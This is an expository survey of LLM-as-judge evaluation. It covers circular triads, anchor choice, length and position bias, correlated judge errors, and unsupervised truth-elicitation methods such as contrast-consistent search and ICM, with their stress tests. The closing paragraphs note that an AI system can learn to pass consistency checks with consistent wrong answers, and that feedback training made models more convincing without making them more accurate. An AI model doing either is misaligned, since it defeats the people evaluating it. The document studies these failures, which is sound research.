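Evaluators can look for inconsistency without fitting any scores by counting circular triads, sets of three outputs in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed this count in 1940 as a test of judges. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a summary of the curl part. The summary is coarse because a large misclosure can occur without a circular triad, as in the 60% example, where A still beats C.

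The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by the largest number possible. Thirty outputs form 4,060 triads, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. A judge who decided each comparison by tossing a coin would produce about 1,015 circular triads, which gives a coefficient of 0.09.

Pokharel and colleagues tested whether small open models could rank people by need. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Qwen and a DeepSeek model) on three groups of 325 to 698 households seeking housing in St. Louis and one group of 500 emergency patients. Each model first compared all 435 pairs among 30 cases from each group. It then compared 40% of the pairs in each full group, twice, with a separate sample of pairs each time. They measured agreement between the two resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs put in the same order minus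 the share put in opposite orders.

Llama had the best coefficient of consistency on all four sets. Qwen gave the most repeatable rankings on all four but had the worst coefficient on three, so the two measures can rank judges differently. A judge that picked a random order each time and based its answers on it would have no circular triads, but its rankings would be worthless.

Pokharel and colleagues found about the same share of circular triads in smaller sets as in larger ones. They drew the smaller sets at random from the larger ones, and a random subset has on average the same share of circular triads as the whole. Their version of the Bradley–Terry model, with equally spaced scores, predicts that the share should fall steeply as sets grow. Because of how they drew the sets, the mismatch does not support their conclusion that the models' errors do not depend on the gap between two cases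 in the way Bradley–Terry assumes.

Neither measure tests whether a ranking is right. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnostics cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that a judge's inconsistency is mostly harmless because it occurs mainly between texts of nearly equal quality. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that a judge will pick each of two such texts about half the time, and a reversed verdict between them hardly affects the scores. A reversal is a real error when the texts differ widely in quality.

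One study tested six small models from OpenAI, Mistral and Google on 200 school texts, which teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand, and on 200 marked student essays. Each model saw every pair in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text both times for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Gemma-3-4B picked the same text both times for only 22% of all pairs, yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent for 78% of pairs, but its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

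Brocai and Becker then checked which measures of consistency went with accurate rankings across the 12 combinations of model and text collection.

| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Consistency on all pairs | +0.56 |
| Consistency on the closest quarter | +0.25 |
| Consistency on the most distant quarter | +0.90 |
| Share of inconsistent triads | −0.61 |

Only the figure for distant pairs was statistically significant. But correlations of 0.56 and −0.61 are not small, and 12 cases from only six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The evidence that distant pairs matter most is stronger than the evidence that the overall measures are useless.

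Most of the inconsistent triads were mild, in that the judge could not distinguish A from B or B from C but could distinguish A from C. This also happens with instruments of limited resolution, because two differences too small to detect can add up to a detectable one. Almost no triads were fully circular. Brocai and Becker counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of presentation. Pokharel and colleagues asked about each pair in only one order, chosen at random, so order effects may have caused some of the circular triads in the housing and hospital data.

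### Comparing everything with one model

Comparing every pair of 22 systems takes 231 comparisons per question. Popular benchmarks save money by comparing each system only with a single reference model. Evaluators call this model an anchor, but its score isn't known independently, as the position of a surveyor's anchor would be. It is more like a hub station from which a surveyor measures one line to every other point. With only those 21 comparisons, the redundancy is zero, so none of them can be checked against the others.

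Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of reference model affects the ranking. They had five open models judge 22 systems on the 750 questions of the Arena-Hard benchmark, first comparing every pair of systems, then comparing the systems with a single reference, using each system in turn as that reference. They compared each single-reference ranking with the same judge's all-pairs ranking.

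With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, τ was 0.957 with the best reference model and 0.766 with the worst. This difference of 0.19 was the largest among the five judges. About 5 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order with the best reference, and about 27 with the worst.

The strongest and weakest systems were the poorest references. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the top system, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 questions, and those questions could not show how the losers ranked against each other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a question informative for a pair of systems if the two systems get different verdicts against the reference. On average, 45% of questions were informative with o3 as the reference, and 61% with the best choice, the mid-ranking o3 Mini.

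Ties reduce the number of benchmark questions that help show which system is better. An evaluator needs about 617 untied questions to show that a system winning 55% of them is better. That requires 1,012 questions in total if 39% are tied and 1,372 if 55% are tied, both more than the 750 available.

The gap between the best and worst references overstates what a typical evaluator would gain, since it compares the two extremes of 22 noisy results. With DeepSeek-V3, the standard deviation across references was only 0.04. The larger problem is that even the all-pairs rankings agreed poorly with human votes on Chatbot Arena, with a τ between 0.33 and 0.51 depending on the judge. Comparing more pairs of systems would remove the errors caused by a bad reference, but not this disagreement.

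### Combining several judges

Evaluators often pool the verdicts of several judges and fit a single set of scores. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each judge its own scores. The method normally requires each judge's comparisons to connect all the outputs, so that a chain of pairs compared by that judge links any two of them. If a judge compares A with B and C with D but never links the two pairs, its scores for A and B can shift together by any amount relative to those for C and D.

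Even when a judge's network is connected, all of that judge's scores can be shifted by an arbitrary constant, just as each of Clarke's pendulum series has its own constant. Yu and colleagues fix these constants by making each judge's scores average zero. They can also handle some judges whose networks are disconnected, but only with extra assumptions that tie the judges' scores together.

A small example shows how pooling judges can hide expert judgment. Answer A to a coding question is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. An expert judge prefers A to B with 62% probability, while two general judges each prefer A with only 15% probability. The pooled probability is 31%, so B ranks first, and more comparisons only make this ranking look more certain.

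Each of the three judges is perfectly consistent, but their pooled verdicts are not. The pooled log-odds are −0.82 for A over B, 2.00 for B over C and 0.77 for A over C. The first two sum to 1.18, so the triangle fails to close by 0.41. With enough comparisons, an evaluator could detect this inconsistency. The method of Yu and colleagues would separate the expert from the other two judges, but its consensus ranking still puts B first. It can show that the judges disagree, but an evaluator needs outside evidence to find out who is right.

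### A bias that closes every triangle

Suppose now that every judge likes long answers, and that each extra 100 words adds 0.4 to an answer's score.

| Answer | Score for quality | Length (words) | Added for length | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 200 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 600 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| C | 0.0 | 400 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A is the best answer, but the judges score B 1.4 above A and so prefer B about 80% of the time. They score A 0.2 above C and B 1.6 above C. Since 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6, the triangle closes exactly.

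Loops of comparisons will still close when a bias adds its own fixed amount to each answer's score. If each answer's length adds *b*ᵢ to its score, the log-odds become (*s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) − (*s*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ), which is still a difference of two scores. The bias therefore falls entirely in the gradient part, and the curl and harmonic parts are zero. A measuring rod of the wrong length changes only the scale of a map, but a bias toward length can change the order of the answers because it shifts their scores by different amounts.

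A preference for whichever answer comes first behaves differently because it depends on the comparison, not the answer. If being first adds *c* to the log-odds, a triangle whose pairs are each judged in only one order has a misclosure of ±*c* or ±3*c*. Loops can therefore reveal this bias, as a loop of longitudes revealed the personal equation of the French observers in Algeria. Evaluators can also cancel it by showing each pair in both orders.

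Repeating a comparison in the same order does not correct for position bias. Norman and colleagues found that two of the judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with their own earlier verdicts more than 95% of the time but favoured one position. Qwen's share of wins for that position was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

### Measuring the shared bias

*AudioJudge* (2025) reports that when people had rated two spoken answers equal, every model tested as a judge preferred the longer one significantly more often. This bias hardly changed the ranking of the systems (the correlation was above 0.9), because such ties made up only about a fifth of the data and no system gained much more than the others. It would distort the ranking more if one system consistently gave longer answers.

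The evidence for text is mixed. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models as judges on 50 pairs of answers, in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter. A similar test compared answers with identical content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other in plain prose.

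| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Two of the five judges leaned slightly the opposite way on length from the other three, which contradicts a passage in the paper saying that all the models preferred shorter answers. All five favoured markdown. If there were no ties, a bias of 0.76 would mean that the judge chose markdown 88% of the time, a difference of 2.0 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

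Markdown may really be easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is wide for most of the AI judges.

Norman and colleagues' findings seem to contradict the results on length. They tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, and found that the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length never exceeded 0.011. They used a single set of instructions and ordinary pairs of answers, in which quality varies along with length. A weak bias toward longer answers could be hard to detect in such data. Soumik's padded pairs isolate length but are few and artificial. Together, the results suggest that a judge's length bias depends on the material and the instructions, so an evaluator would have to measure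 it for each use.

### Why more judges may not help

Adding judges averages out the errors that they make independently. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then *n* judges contain as much information about their average error rate as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges there are, this figure cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. Sixteen sightings of Polaris in one night had the same limitation, because they shared the observer's personal equation.

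Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these correlations on 400 pairs with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. Ten verdicts from five smaller open models, each with two kinds of prompt, counted as about 3.7 on the same pairs. Mixing six leading models with five small ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority verdict was less accurate (91.5%) than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

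Some of the correlation among the best judges may come from the labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error. Suppose 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge also made independent errors on about 4% of the pairs. The judges would appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.44. Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels at random, which hardly changed the result. However, they report this test for the weaker judges, whose own errors are far more common.

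Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used better labels, from 100 people per item. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas those of independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

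Evaluators therefore need anchors to find a shared bias, and the anchors must differ in the property that causes it. If experts had marked answers A, B and C in the table above, they would have put B 0.2 below A, while the judges put it 1.4 above. The judges would then have overrated B by 1.6 relative to A for 400 extra words, or 0.4 per 100 words, and comparing C with A gives the same rate. If all three answers had been 400 words long, the bias would have raised their scores equally, and evaluators could not have separated it from the free shift. When the scale of the marks is unknown, evaluators need at least three anchors to solve for the shift, the scale and the effect of length, and a fourth to check the result.

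Soumik's pairs serve a similar purpose without expert marks. The two answers in a pair have identical content, so the true difference in content is known to be zero and any consistent preference measures the bias. An evaluator can build such pairs only for a bias that somebody has already thought of.

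## Extending a few verified answers through logical relations, 2022 to 2026

Pairwise scores can rank answers, but many questions have answers that are either right or wrong, and right answers must agree with one another. For example, a proof that a number is prime also shows that every answer calling it composite is wrong. A few verified answers might therefore settle many others, much as one measured base gives the length of every side in a chain of triangles. Since 2022 researchers have used such logical relations to look for the true answers among a language model's outputs, in some cases without verifying any of them.

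### One verified answer

Suppose an AI system has made six claims about a 30-digit number *N*.

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| A | *N* is prime |
| B | *N* is composite |
| C | *N* has exactly two divisors |
| D | a prime no larger than √*N* divides *N* |
| E | the smallest prime factor of *N* is 7 |
| F | the smallest prime factor of *N* is 11 |

A and C are equivalent, and so are B and D. A and B are negations of each other, so exactly one is true. E and F are conflicting answers to one question, so at most one is true, and either would imply B. Only four of the 64 ways to mark the six claims true or false satisfy all these relations. The next table shows what follows when a person checks one claim.

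| Result of the check | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E is true | false | true | false | true | true | false |
| E is false | ? | ? | ? | ? | false | ? |
| A is true | true | false | true | false | false | false |
| A is false | false | true | false | true | ? | ? |

If two statements are equivalent or one negates the other, labeling either one always determines the label of the other. A conflict or one-way implication does so for only one of the two possible labels, true or false. Verifying a correct answer therefore rules out every answer that conflicts with it, but finding a wrong answer reveals little about the others.

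Now suppose the person checked E with a faulty program, which reported that 7 divides *N* when *N* is prime. She marks A and C false and B, D and E true, and all five labels are wrong. Every relation still holds, so there is no misclosure to reveal the error. The same thing happened in the height network when its only anchor was 0.50 m too high.

Checking F as well would not help, because F is false whether the smallest factor is 7 or *N* is prime. Checking A with a different program would give a result that contradicts the one for E. She would then know that one of the two checks was wrong, but she would need a third check to find out which.

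### Relations that somebody misjudges

The relations in this example are certain, but when answers are in ordinary language, a person or a model has to judge whether two of them mean the same thing. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested seven open models on judging whether a candidate answer agrees with a reference answer. The best model was about 95% accurate on a balanced set of 150 answers. The benchmark's creators had reported only 67% accuracy for a standard rule-based program, which failed mainly on answers that were algebraically equivalent to the reference but written differently.

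Suppose a chain of *k* negations and equivalences connects a verified answer to another one, and somebody misjudges each relation with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The label at the far end is right if the number of mistakes is even, which has the probability

(1 + (1 − 2*q*)ᵏ) ÷ 2

| Relations in the chain | Label right if *q* = 1% | Label right if *q* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
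| 5 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 91% | 67% |
| 20 | 83% | 56% |
| 50 | 68% | 50% |

A length carried through a chain of triangles remains useful over a long distance, but a label has only two values, so after enough links it is no better than a random guess. Loops help detect errors, because the relations in a loop contradict each other if an odd number of them are wrong. Two errors in the same loop cancel and go undetected.

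### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without verified answers. They used a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each yes-no question, they wrote one statement answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and recorded the activations for both. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" statement, and did the same for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself.

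They then trained a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that a statement is true. Call the two probabilities *y* and *n*. Training minimises the average over all questions of

(*y* + *n* − 1)² + (the smaller of *y* and *n*)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term rewards confident answers. Burns and colleagues called the method contrast-consistent search.

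Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. The averages exclude a sixth model because its developers had trained it on most of the questions. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

The method cannot show which side of the probe means "true". A probe that gives *y* = 0.9 and *n* = 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, and so does the reversed probe, which gives 0.1 and 0.9. (When the two probabilities do not add up to exactly 1, reversing the probe changes the loss slightly, but the change is unrelated to truth.) Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, which requires knowing the answers.

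Consistency between statements and their negations doesn't determine which side of a probe means "true". This is a datum defect. Verified answers can settle it, but one is not enough when the probe is often wrong. If the probe separates true from false 71% of the time, a researcher who picks the direction that matches one verified answer will be wrong 29% of the time. Going by the majority of five verified answers lowers the risk to 15%, and using eleven lowers it to 7%.

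Burns and colleagues also describe a way, in principle, to tell which side of the probe means true without using labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the side where it lands is the false side. This works because swapping true and false changes the rule for "and" but not the rule for negation. The joined statement fixes the direction as a measured distance fixes the scale in a network of angles. The method depends on the model handling joined statements correctly. It would not prove that the probe tracks truth, because a person with mistaken beliefs also rejects a statement that joins one of those beliefs to its opposite.

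The same ambiguity arises when estimating judges' error rates without correct labels. Suppose 30% of answers are right, and a judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge would produce the same pattern of verdicts if 70% of answers were right and it accepted 10% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Zhang and Martinez resolve this by assuming that a judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, or by including some labelled answers.

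### Any feature will do

Besides the direction, consistency leaves open how the probe divides the questions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss with any division of the questions into two groups. It gives *y* = 1 and *n* = 0 to every question in one group and *y* = 0 and *n* = 1 to every question in the other. The loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero.

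With 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such divisions, because each question and its negation form a small separate network with its own datum. Only the probe's simple form, a weighted sum of activations, links the questions. Farquhar and colleagues note that the proof shows that bad probes exist, but not whether training finds them. That depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

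They tested this with film reviews, which the probes were meant to classify as positive or negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). In many of the 50 training runs, the contrast-consistent probe instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion.

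Farquhar and colleagues also found that a standard statistical method, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, gives much the same predictions without the consistency loss. The original success therefore probably came more from pairing the statements than from the logical relation between them.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, linked the questions to each other much more tightly. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of true/false labels with a high score on

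α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability is the sum, over all the labelled examples, of the log probability that a language model gives to one example's label when shown all the others. A contradiction is a pair of labels that breaks a simple rule, such as marking two different answers to one problem as true. The weight α is between 20 and 50.

1. Label eight randomly chosen examples at random and fix any contradictions.
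2. Pick another example, strongly favouring those that have a logical relation to one already labelled.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the other labelled examples.
4. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent pair of labels for the two and keep the pair with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only with some probability, which is smaller for larger falls and shrinks as the search continues.

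Steps 2 to 5 repeat about two to four times per example, and the search can return to an example and change its label. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the labels. The table gives the percentage of test items the trained models got right.

| Task | ICM | Contrast-consistent search | Labels from GPT-4o | Human or benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
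| Is this answer a common misconception? | 90.9 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | not tested | 77.0 | 80.5 |

The human labels for the third task came from single crowd workers, so they were less reliable than those for the other tasks. Wen and colleagues recruited five people for the fourth task, who were right only 60% of the time. The researchers thought their results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the experiments after deleting the correct labels from the files, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

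ICM uses no verified answers, so something else must determine which way round its labels go. Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. A statement and its reverse cannot both be true, and four labellings make exactly one statement in each pair true. Mutual predictability is higher for the two that treat lying and cheating alike. The model's existing understanding of "harmless", a word the task supplies, decides between those two and so serves as the datum.

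ICM fails when the model lacks the concept behind the labels. Wen and colleagues constructed pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model did not associate good poetry with the sun.

Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability, rather than the logical rules, with most of ICM's success. Without the rules, ICM did only moderately worse on common misconceptions, but when comparing replies it nearly always gave every example the same label. Relations that come from the model's own predictions are weaker evidence than logical ones, because a mistaken idea that the model applies consistently also makes labels predictable.

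They also tried ICM on a large commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a scoring model on those labels, and used the scoring model to train an assistant. On average, a stronger model scored this assistant level with one trained on professional human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

### Three stress tests

Most tests of these methods use questions where truth is the most obvious difference between the statements. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which had not been trained as assistants.

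They tested contrast-consistent search, the simpler statistical method, and a method related to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which researchers train a probe on simple statements with known labels, here about which of two numbers is larger, and apply it to harder questions. For some results they report the probability that a method scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for a method that guesses.

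The first group of tests added another feature that a method could pick up instead of truth. In one test, the prompt gave a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem and said that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Changing the punctuation of one solution instead lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2.

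The methods failed more clearly on political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels correctly matched political leaning better than factual correctness. But every method except some combinations of many probes still labelled by political leaning when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, all the methods without correct labels for the task, except the repeated relabelling, followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

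The second group had unbalanced classes, as when nearly all the examples are harmless. Contrast-consistent search subtracts the average of the "Yes" statements, and if every claim in the set is correct, this also subtracts the difference between true and false. The probes did worse on maths solutions when all the training examples were correct. But when all were incorrect, they did as well as with a balanced set or better, which Canavan and colleagues found surprising. The subtraction argument gives no way to predict which of the two cases would be harmless.

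Imbalance lowered scores more on sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly installed malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard generalization scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

For the third group, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer and should get scores in the middle. They measured the share of variance in the combined scores that came from the maths, which is 50% if a method scores the two kinds alike and close to 100% if it keeps the opinions near the middle. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some scored above 0.8 on the maths alone. Users could not tell from these scores which questions had no correct answer.

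### Easy labels at one end of the chain

Canavan and colleagues hoped that easy labels would steer unsupervised methods away from the wrong features. In one version they trained a probe on the sum of the contrast-consistent loss for the hard questions and an ordinary loss for the easy ones. In another they took 128 or 256 probes and weighted each by its performance on the easy questions, so that a probe scoring 0.9 got about 20 times the weight of one scoring 0.6.

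The combinations sometimes did better than either approach alone, but none did so reliably. On the computer commands, they also apparently stayed at or below 0.75, so adding the unsupervised part was worse than using the easy labels alone with the larger model.

Easy labels are like several bases measured side by side at one end of a chain of triangles. They agree with one another and fix the scale there, but they provide no check on the scale at the far end, which is why Roy measured his second base seventy miles from the first.

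The weakness is easy to see in a small model. Write *t* = +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *m* = +1 if most people believe it and −1 if they do not. Suppose a probe's score is

*at* + *bm*

For statements about which number is larger, nearly everybody is right, so *t* = *m* and the score is (*a* + *b*)*t*. Labels on these statements can show only that *a* + *b* is positive. On hard questions where most people are wrong, *m* = −*t* and the score is (*a* − *b*)*t*. A probe with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 therefore gets every easy statement right and all of these hard ones wrong. One verified answer to a question that most people get wrong would reveal the problem, while a thousand more easy labels would not.

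According to a remark in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues), training only on easy examples works poorly if the hard ones differ from them enough. Canavan and colleagues point out that people will want these methods most where nobody has correct labels for the hard questions, so a failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

### What agreement between judges rules out

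A user without verified answers might ask several judges and look for agreement. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, works out what their verdicts prove by logic alone. If two judges disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree on everything, no evaluation of them can be excluded, and both may have got every answer right or every answer wrong. (Strictly, full agreement does exclude one thing, which is that the two have different scores.)

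Disagreements between two judges set a minimum on their combined errors. If they differ on 20 of 100 answers, they made at least 20 errors between them, so at least one judge made 10 or more. With no disagreements the minimum is zero, so this kind of logic could not have exposed the wrong answers on which Kohli's nine judges all agreed.

Corrada-Emmanuel proposes an alarm that goes off when no possible set of correct answers would let every judge meet a required accuracy. His example has 25 pairs of AI outputs, for which the correct verdict is "a", "b" or "tie". A panel of the benchmark's creators chose "a" 5 times, "b" 10 times and "tie" 10 times, while GPT-4 chose them 4, 18 and 3 times. He reports that requiring more than 46% accuracy on each kind of verdict would set off the alarm.

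That figure seems too low. If the correct verdicts were 6 "a", 15 "b" and 4 ties, the panel could have been right on 5, 10 and 4 of them and GPT-4 on 4, 15 and 3, so each would have been right on at least two thirds of every kind. The alarm would go off only if the requirement were above two thirds. Either way, the alarm can show that some judge is failing but not which one, because counts of verdicts give no reason to favour one judge or one label over another.

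### How many anchors, and how good

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have extended verified answers through explicit logical relations while varying how many there were or how many were wrong. The closest studies vary the amount of labelled data in other ways.

*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) reports that a small model trained on 200 labelled examples scored 26.6. The researchers then trained a verifier on a small number of labels, used it to pick 2,911 of 100,000 unlabelled examples, and added those to the training set, which raised the score to 30.1. Training on 3,000 correct labels gave 30.6, so in this one setting the verifier's choices were almost as useful as about the same number of correct labels.

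The benefit of extra labels can also shrink quickly. In *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (2025), a model that answers questions about pictures scored 0.62 on one benchmark when it started from labels for 1% of the data, 0.77 with 5% and 0.78 with 10%. On another benchmark, the scores were 0.55, 0.66 and 0.67. Where the labelled examples lie may matter more than adding more of them, but these figures do not test that.

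Wen and colleagues came nearest to testing wrong anchors. Using an 8-billion-parameter model and the questions about common misconceptions, they started ICM from eight correct, eight random or eight wrong labels. Even with eight wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately. This is reassuring about ICM but is little evidence about anchors, because ICM's search can change its starting labels, while a survey adjustment that holds a wrong height fixed cannot correct it.

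Holding inferred answers fixed is risky for the same reason. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) notes that when a model learns from its own labels, wrong ones can mislead it and errors accumulate. The American surveyors had the same trouble when they fitted each new arc between old computed positions. Many training methods therefore use only labels the model is confident in, which helps only if those labels are usually right.

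### Conditions that a survey meets

Least squares and Baarda's tests work well in surveying partly because surveyors know roughly how large their errors are. They estimate this by comparing measurements from different nights, observers and instruments, as the National Geodetic Survey did for bearings from Polaris. Zhang and Martinez show how badly estimates of error can go wrong with language models. They collected ten verdicts on each of 250 answers from seven judges under three sets of instructions. They then used a standard statistical model, which treats the ten verdicts as independent, to calculate 95% ranges for how often a judge accepts a wrong answer. None of the 42 ranges contained the value computed from human labels.

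The errors were also strongly correlated. On the balanced questions, ten verdicts from one judge carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, so asking again adds little. Zhang and Martinez's improved model estimates this correlation, and on those questions 90% of its ranges for that error rate and for the share of right answers contained the values calculated from human labels. The model does not remove errors that the judge makes consistently. Where the judge accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates, labelling some answers improves the estimate of the overall share that are right, but not the verdict on any individual answer.

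Surveyors also rely on exact relations, such as the sum of a triangle's angles, and their measurements come close to satisfying them. Negation is an exact relation in logic, but models do not follow it closely. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 small models that answer questions with probabilities. The probabilities of "yes" for a question and its negation should add up to 1, but with one wording of the negated question, they came within 0.05 of doing so in only 7% of cases on average. These misclosures may come from the wording of the question rather than from factual errors, so adjusting the answers to remove them may correct the wrong thing.

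Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. Feng included a reference model that gives every possible answer the same probability, whatever the question. It was right 39.8% of the time, the rate expected by chance, but scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, while the real models scored between 56.5 and 83.9.

Unlike the landmarks in a land survey, an AI system can be trained to pass a consistency check, and it may learn to do so by giving consistent answers that are wrong. Canavan and colleagues cite work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. They did not test models that might deliberately interfere with the methods. Burns and colleagues did not test models that lie, because they knew of no suitable test.
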